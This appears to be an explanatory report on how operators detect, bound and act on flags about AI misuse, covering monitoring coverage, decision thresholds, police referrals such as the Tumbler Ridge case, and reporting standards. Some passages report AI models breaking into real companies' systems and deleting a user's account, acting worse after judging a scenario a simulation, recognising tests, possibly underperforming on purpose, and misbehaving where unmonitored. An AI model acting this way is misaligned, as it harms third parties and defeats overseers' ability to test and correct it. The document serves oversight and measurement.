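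Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during this period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful replies. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

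This is reassuring about the 62, since staff read all of them. The 30 are a small sample, and finding nothing in them is compatible with about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. Sonnet 5 may also have failed to flag some harmful requests. The Next Web reports that discovering the gap made Anthropic think it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about. That inference is sensible because the gap had lasted eleven months and the company's previous risk assessment had not considered these platforms.

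After the break-ins, Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitors now cover more traffic, but the company still has to measure how well they detect misconduct in the newly covered traffic.

### What a transcript cannot show

Even a perfect search of every transcript cannot find harm that the transcripts don't record. The woman who asked about her colleagues might accuse one of them the next morning, after the transcript ends, and that colleague never used the chatbot. The people who did worse at arithmetic after losing their AI assistant had transcripts full of correct answers.

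Agents' transcripts record actions, but they have the same limitation. During one of the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a real company. The transcript shows the deletion but not what the user lost. Harm is hard to see in a transcript, and Anthropic suggests this may be why its monitor flagged the internal research model's reasoning but not its actions.

The bound of 0.006 percent in the earlier example therefore applies to transcripts that contain the trace, not to users who come to harm. An operator can bound harm only by following up a sample of users.

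Waiting for complaints is not enough to find harm, even when the victims are companies. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations whose systems its models had entered, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

### When a model recognises a test

Developers also search for bad behaviour by testing a model before release. Anthropic writes that its tests gave no warning of misconduct as severe as in the break-ins. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. No number of clean results on other tests could put a bound on what a model would do in that situation.

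A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company's methods for measuring it are imperfect, and that a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform.

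Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. If 1,000 tests find no harmful behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its rate. But only about 100 of those tests could have revealed harmful behaviour, so the bound for situations the model does not recognise as tests is about 3 percent. If the model recognises every test, running more of the same kind will never lower the bound for those situations.

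Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after calling it a simulation. They could therefore take such actions less often in real systems, provided they recognise those systems as real.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so developers can't rely on its written reasoning to tell whether it did. They can, however, make tests more realistic and check whether the results change. They also need to examine real use, although the model may still know that someone is monitoring it. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers think. If so, a model could misbehave mainly where it expects no monitoring, and unmonitored traffic would contain more misconduct than the monitored traffic suggests.

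## Decide what to do about a flag and how to report it

An operator usually has to respond to a flag before it knows whether the flag is right, and ignoring the flag can also be a mistake. The operator therefore has to consider both how probable the relevant claim is and how bad each kind of error would be.

### When to act

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C1 the cost of acting when it is false, and C2 the cost of not acting when it is true. If the operator acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C2. Acting costs less on average when

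p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the rule

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a detector looks for users planning a cyberattack, and a flag has a 15 percent chance of being right. That is the same chance as for conversations that both the earlier detector and an independent second reviewer flagged. The operator is considering a human review and a ban. The costs are invented, and only their ratio matters.

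| | Human review | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting wrongly (C1) | 1 | 15 |
| Cost of wrongly not acting (C2) | 20 | 20 |
| Act if the probability exceeds | 1/21, about 5% | 15/35, about 43% |
| Expected cost of acting at 15% | 0.85 | 12.75 |
| Expected cost of not acting at 15% | 3 | 3 |

The operator should have someone review the conversation before deciding whether to ban the user. If the reviewer keeps 90 percent of true flags and only 5 percent of false ones, a flag she keeps has about a 76 percent chance of being right, which is high enough to make a ban reasonable. If she tends to repeat the earlier mistakes and keeps 60 percent of the false flags, the chance is only about 21 percent, which is too low to justify a ban.

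If a flagged case has a 15 percent chance of being real, acting on it is the better choice only if missing a real case is more than 5.7 times as bad as acting wrongly (0.85 / 0.15). People will disagree about how bad each mistake is, but they may find it easier to agree on whether a missed attack is that much worse than a wrongful ban.

C2 should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If half of banned attackers open another account, the ban prevents half as much harm, so C2 falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold for a ban rises to 60 percent.

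An operator also has to use the probability of the claim that would justify the action. For the conversations flagged twice, the chance of harm was about 1.5 percent, so an operator that used 15 percent to justify a response to harm would overstate that chance tenfold.

### Match the action to the claim

Actions differ in what the operator has to believe before taking them, as well as in their cost.

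| Action | Claim it needs | Cost if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | The detector fired | Storage and some loss of privacy |
| Have a person review it | The trace may be present | Staff time, and a stranger reads a private conversation |
| Warn the user | The trace is present | Annoyance, and less attention to later warnings |
| Restrict an account | The user broke a rule | An innocent person loses access |
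| Retrain the model | The model performs the act often enough to matter | Wasted work, and possibly a worse model |
| Withdraw the model | Its acts cause serious harm, or probably will | Everyone loses a useful service |
| Notify the authorities | Somebody faces a serious and credible risk | Police question or arrest an innocent person |
| Accuse someone publicly | Every part of the accusation | Damage to a reputation, which is hard to repair |

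The action should also target whoever performed the act. Restricting the account of the woman who asked about her colleagues would make no sense, because the chatbot wrote the flagged reply. Her conversation might justify warning her, and many similar conversations might justify retraining the model.

The wording of a public accusation can also add claims. For example, saying that an agent sabotaged a company, not just that it deleted a database, requires evidence of intent.

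An operator can start with a mild response and become stricter if the behaviour continues. OpenAI does this when users try to make ChatGPT produce sexual images of children, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). It suspends the user for 24 hours and shows a warning that points to specialist help, and it permanently bans accounts that repeatedly break the rules. But repeated flags can all have the same innocent cause. For example, a crime novelist could trigger a dozen in a week.

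Better detectors also change which actions are reasonable. A new image classifier described in the same article flagged 48 percent fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones. Its precision is therefore about 1.9 times as high (1 / 0.52), consistent with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is twice as likely to be abusive.

### Precaution and punishment

When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the rule can favour acting on weak evidence. Suppose that failing to stop a killing is 10,000 times as bad as sending police to an innocent person's home, and that the police would always prevent the killing. The rule then favours sending them if the probability of a killing is above about 1 in 10,000. If the police would prevent only one killing in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,000. An operator can restore an account it wrongly suspended, but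 if it waits for better evidence, the attack may happen first.

This argument can justify almost anything if C2 is large enough. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, police might visit nearly 10,000 innocent people for each real attacker. Each mistake would also do more harm as the number of visits rose, because officers would have less time for each report and people with violent thoughts might stop telling anyone about them. The operator should also compare a drastic action with milder ones, not only with doing nothing. If a human can review the conversation within an hour, the possibility of a killing justifies an urgent review before it justifies a call to the police.

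Punishment needs more than a favourable result from the formula, which lets a large benefit to others outweigh the loss to an innocent person. Many people reject that trade-off when the loss is a punishment. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, C1 is ten times C2 and the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent. Even 91 percent precision would describe flagged people in general, and a person facing punishment can reasonably demand evidence about what he himself did.

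Two arrests that followed reports by OpenAI show how much the other evidence matters. In Florida, a man told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. Before arresting him, detectives compared the chats with messages he had sent directly to her and found a consistent pattern, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). Those messages mattered because they were evidence of what he had done outside the chat. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). His lawyer said that he had never owned the guns he described to ChatGPT.

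In Brazil, police arrested a farmer who had talked to ChatGPT over two months about killing his eight-year-old son. They seized a rope with a noose and bottles of unknown substances, according to vb.kg's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag, while investigators were still trying to establish whether he had prepared a crime. His lawyer says he was writing nonsense and took no practical steps. OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so they couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged him. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that experts stress the need to examine the whole conversation.

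Protecting the child was urgent, and a flag this detailed was a good reason to investigate. Whether it justified 54 days in custody is much less clear and depends on what else the police knew.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

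In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, confirmed that an automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account and that human reviewers had then examined it. They decided it broke OpenAI's rules but did not find the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI required for a referral to police. OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids excessive referrals partly because an unannounced police visit can be distressing (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

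OpenAI therefore required a violation of its rules for a ban, and an imminent and credible risk to other people for a referral. Setting a different requirement for each action is sensible, but the threshold for referral may still have been too high, or the reviewers may have misjudged the case.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria so that reviewers can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account if it found the account today. OpenAI had started revising the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. An operator that lowers its threshold should also apply the new threshold to recent cases it decided not to refer.

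After the ban, the attacker used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. OpenAI promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and to review the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

Families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have filed 41 lawsuits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). The plaintiffs say that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's lawyers reply that the company had no legal duty to warn the police and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 3 December, a judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may show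 how specific the warning signs were.

We can't tell whether a referral to the police would have prevented the Canadian school shooting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny* reports that the police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have led them to act differently, or it might have added little to what they knew. In the article, a researcher on youth violence calls the decision not to refer "a missed opportunity", while a human rights lawyer warns against making AI companies a surveillance arm of the police.

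A Korean lawyer quoted by 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, says that under Korean law a company may face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports a user. He adds that a company that screens conversations may carry more responsibility than one that doesn't. If courts take that view, some companies will have a reason to monitor less.

### Cases chosen because harm followed

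The public learned about this account because its user killed eight people. If she had never attacked anyone, the ban would probably have stayed private, like other bans for violent content. We therefore can't tell from this case how often such flags precede violence.

Suppose one user among the similar accounts OpenAI banned in a year committed a murder. If OpenAI banned 20 such accounts, the risk after a ban would be 5 percent. If it banned 20,000, the risk would be 0.005 percent. The news reports would read the same in both cases, because they describe only the flag that came before an attack. Setting a referral policy also requires knowing how many flags were not followed by an attack.

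Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to choose a threshold that would have caught this attacker, but it is hard to find out how many harmless users would exceed it. One case can still reveal weaknesses in a process. For example, the second account is enough to show that a banned user can return.

Reports of successful referrals have the same selection problem. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and that they were helping to disrupt violent plans. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not publish the number of arrests, a comparison with earlier quarters, or the number of users or conversations behind the figure. OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases, including the Brazilian arrest. Two cases are weak evidence about the other referrals, especially since the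 company chose them.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. To make the report useful for judging the policy, OpenAI would need to follow up all referrals, or a random sample of them, and also a sample of flagged users it did not refer. Even then, it would be hard to count prevented attacks, because someone who never attacks anyone after a police visit may never have intended to.

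### What different rules require

Some rules apply to the material itself, so nobody has to predict what else the user will do. For example, child sexual abuse images are already illegal, and OpenAI reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, although several can concern the same user or image.

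Other rules apply to an act without requiring proof that it harmed anyone. A Florida law, for example, makes it a crime to send or post a written threat to kill someone if another person may be able to see it. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes a woman charged under this law after a reviewer at Anthropic judged an entry she had written to Claude to be a credible threat. A court may have to decide whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as something another person may see.

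The EU AI Act sets a more demanding test for manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), in *Chapter II*, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that all these conditions must be met.

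The European Commission's guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm Freshfields notes in its summary that the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

A detector of manipulative phrases provides evidence only about the technique. A regulator would need other evidence of impaired decisions and significant harm, especially since more frequent manipulative cues did not detectably increase persuasion in Google DeepMind's policy experiments.

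The words "reasonably likely" mean that a regulator can act before anyone is harmed. A randomised trial showing that a technique leads people into bad financial decisions could support a finding of likely harm, even if nobody had identified a person hurt by a deployed system. The article also covers unintended distortion, if the technique causes it. But the word "purposefully" means that the regulator may still have to consider what the technique was for.

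### A reporting checklist

The Korean lawyer recommends that companies decide in advance who may escalate a case and by what criteria, and keep a record of each decision that nobody can alter later. That record, and any report based on it, should include:

- the detector, its version, its threshold and what it reads;
- the claim, an alternative at the same level, and what finding would overturn the claim;
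- how people labelled the test cases and how often they agreed;
- the sensitivity and false positive rate on comparable traffic, with their uncertainty;
- the probability that a flag is right, with the base rate or range of base rates behind it;
- the number of flags and of confirmed cases, and whether these are users, conversations or messages;
- what share of the traffic the detector scanned, and how the team looked for missed cases;
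- the evidence that anyone was impaired and that the act was the cause, or a statement that there is none;
- the evidence about motive, or a statement that there is none;
- the action taken, the costs that the operator assumed, and how the person affected can appeal.

Even careful organisations overstate findings, as Anthropic acknowledged when it corrected its first account of what its models had believed during the break-ins. Suppose that a company announces:

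> Last month, our monitor caught the chatbot manipulating 10,094 users into believing in plots against them.

The sentence treats every flag as a correct one and every conversation as a separate user. It also claims that the users came to believe something because of the replies, and the word "manipulating" suggests a motive. With invented results from a follow-up check, an accurate version would be:

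> Last month, our detector for replies that confirm unfounded beliefs (version 2.3, threshold 0.8) scanned one million conversations and flagged 10,094. An LLM judge kept 585 of these. Our staff read a random 200 of the 585 and found 29 with a reply that treated a user's unsupported suspicion as fact. This suggests that the 585 include about 85 such conversations, plausibly between 60 and 120. The detector and judge together found 86 of 100 test conversations we had planted, so the total is probably closer to 100, or about 1 in 10,000. The total could be higher if real cases are harder to find than our planted ones. We do not know how many users were involved, whether their suspicions were false, whether the replies changed what they believed, or whether anyone came to harm. We have not investigated why the model replied as it did. We are reviewing the flagged conversations and have not restricted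 any accounts.
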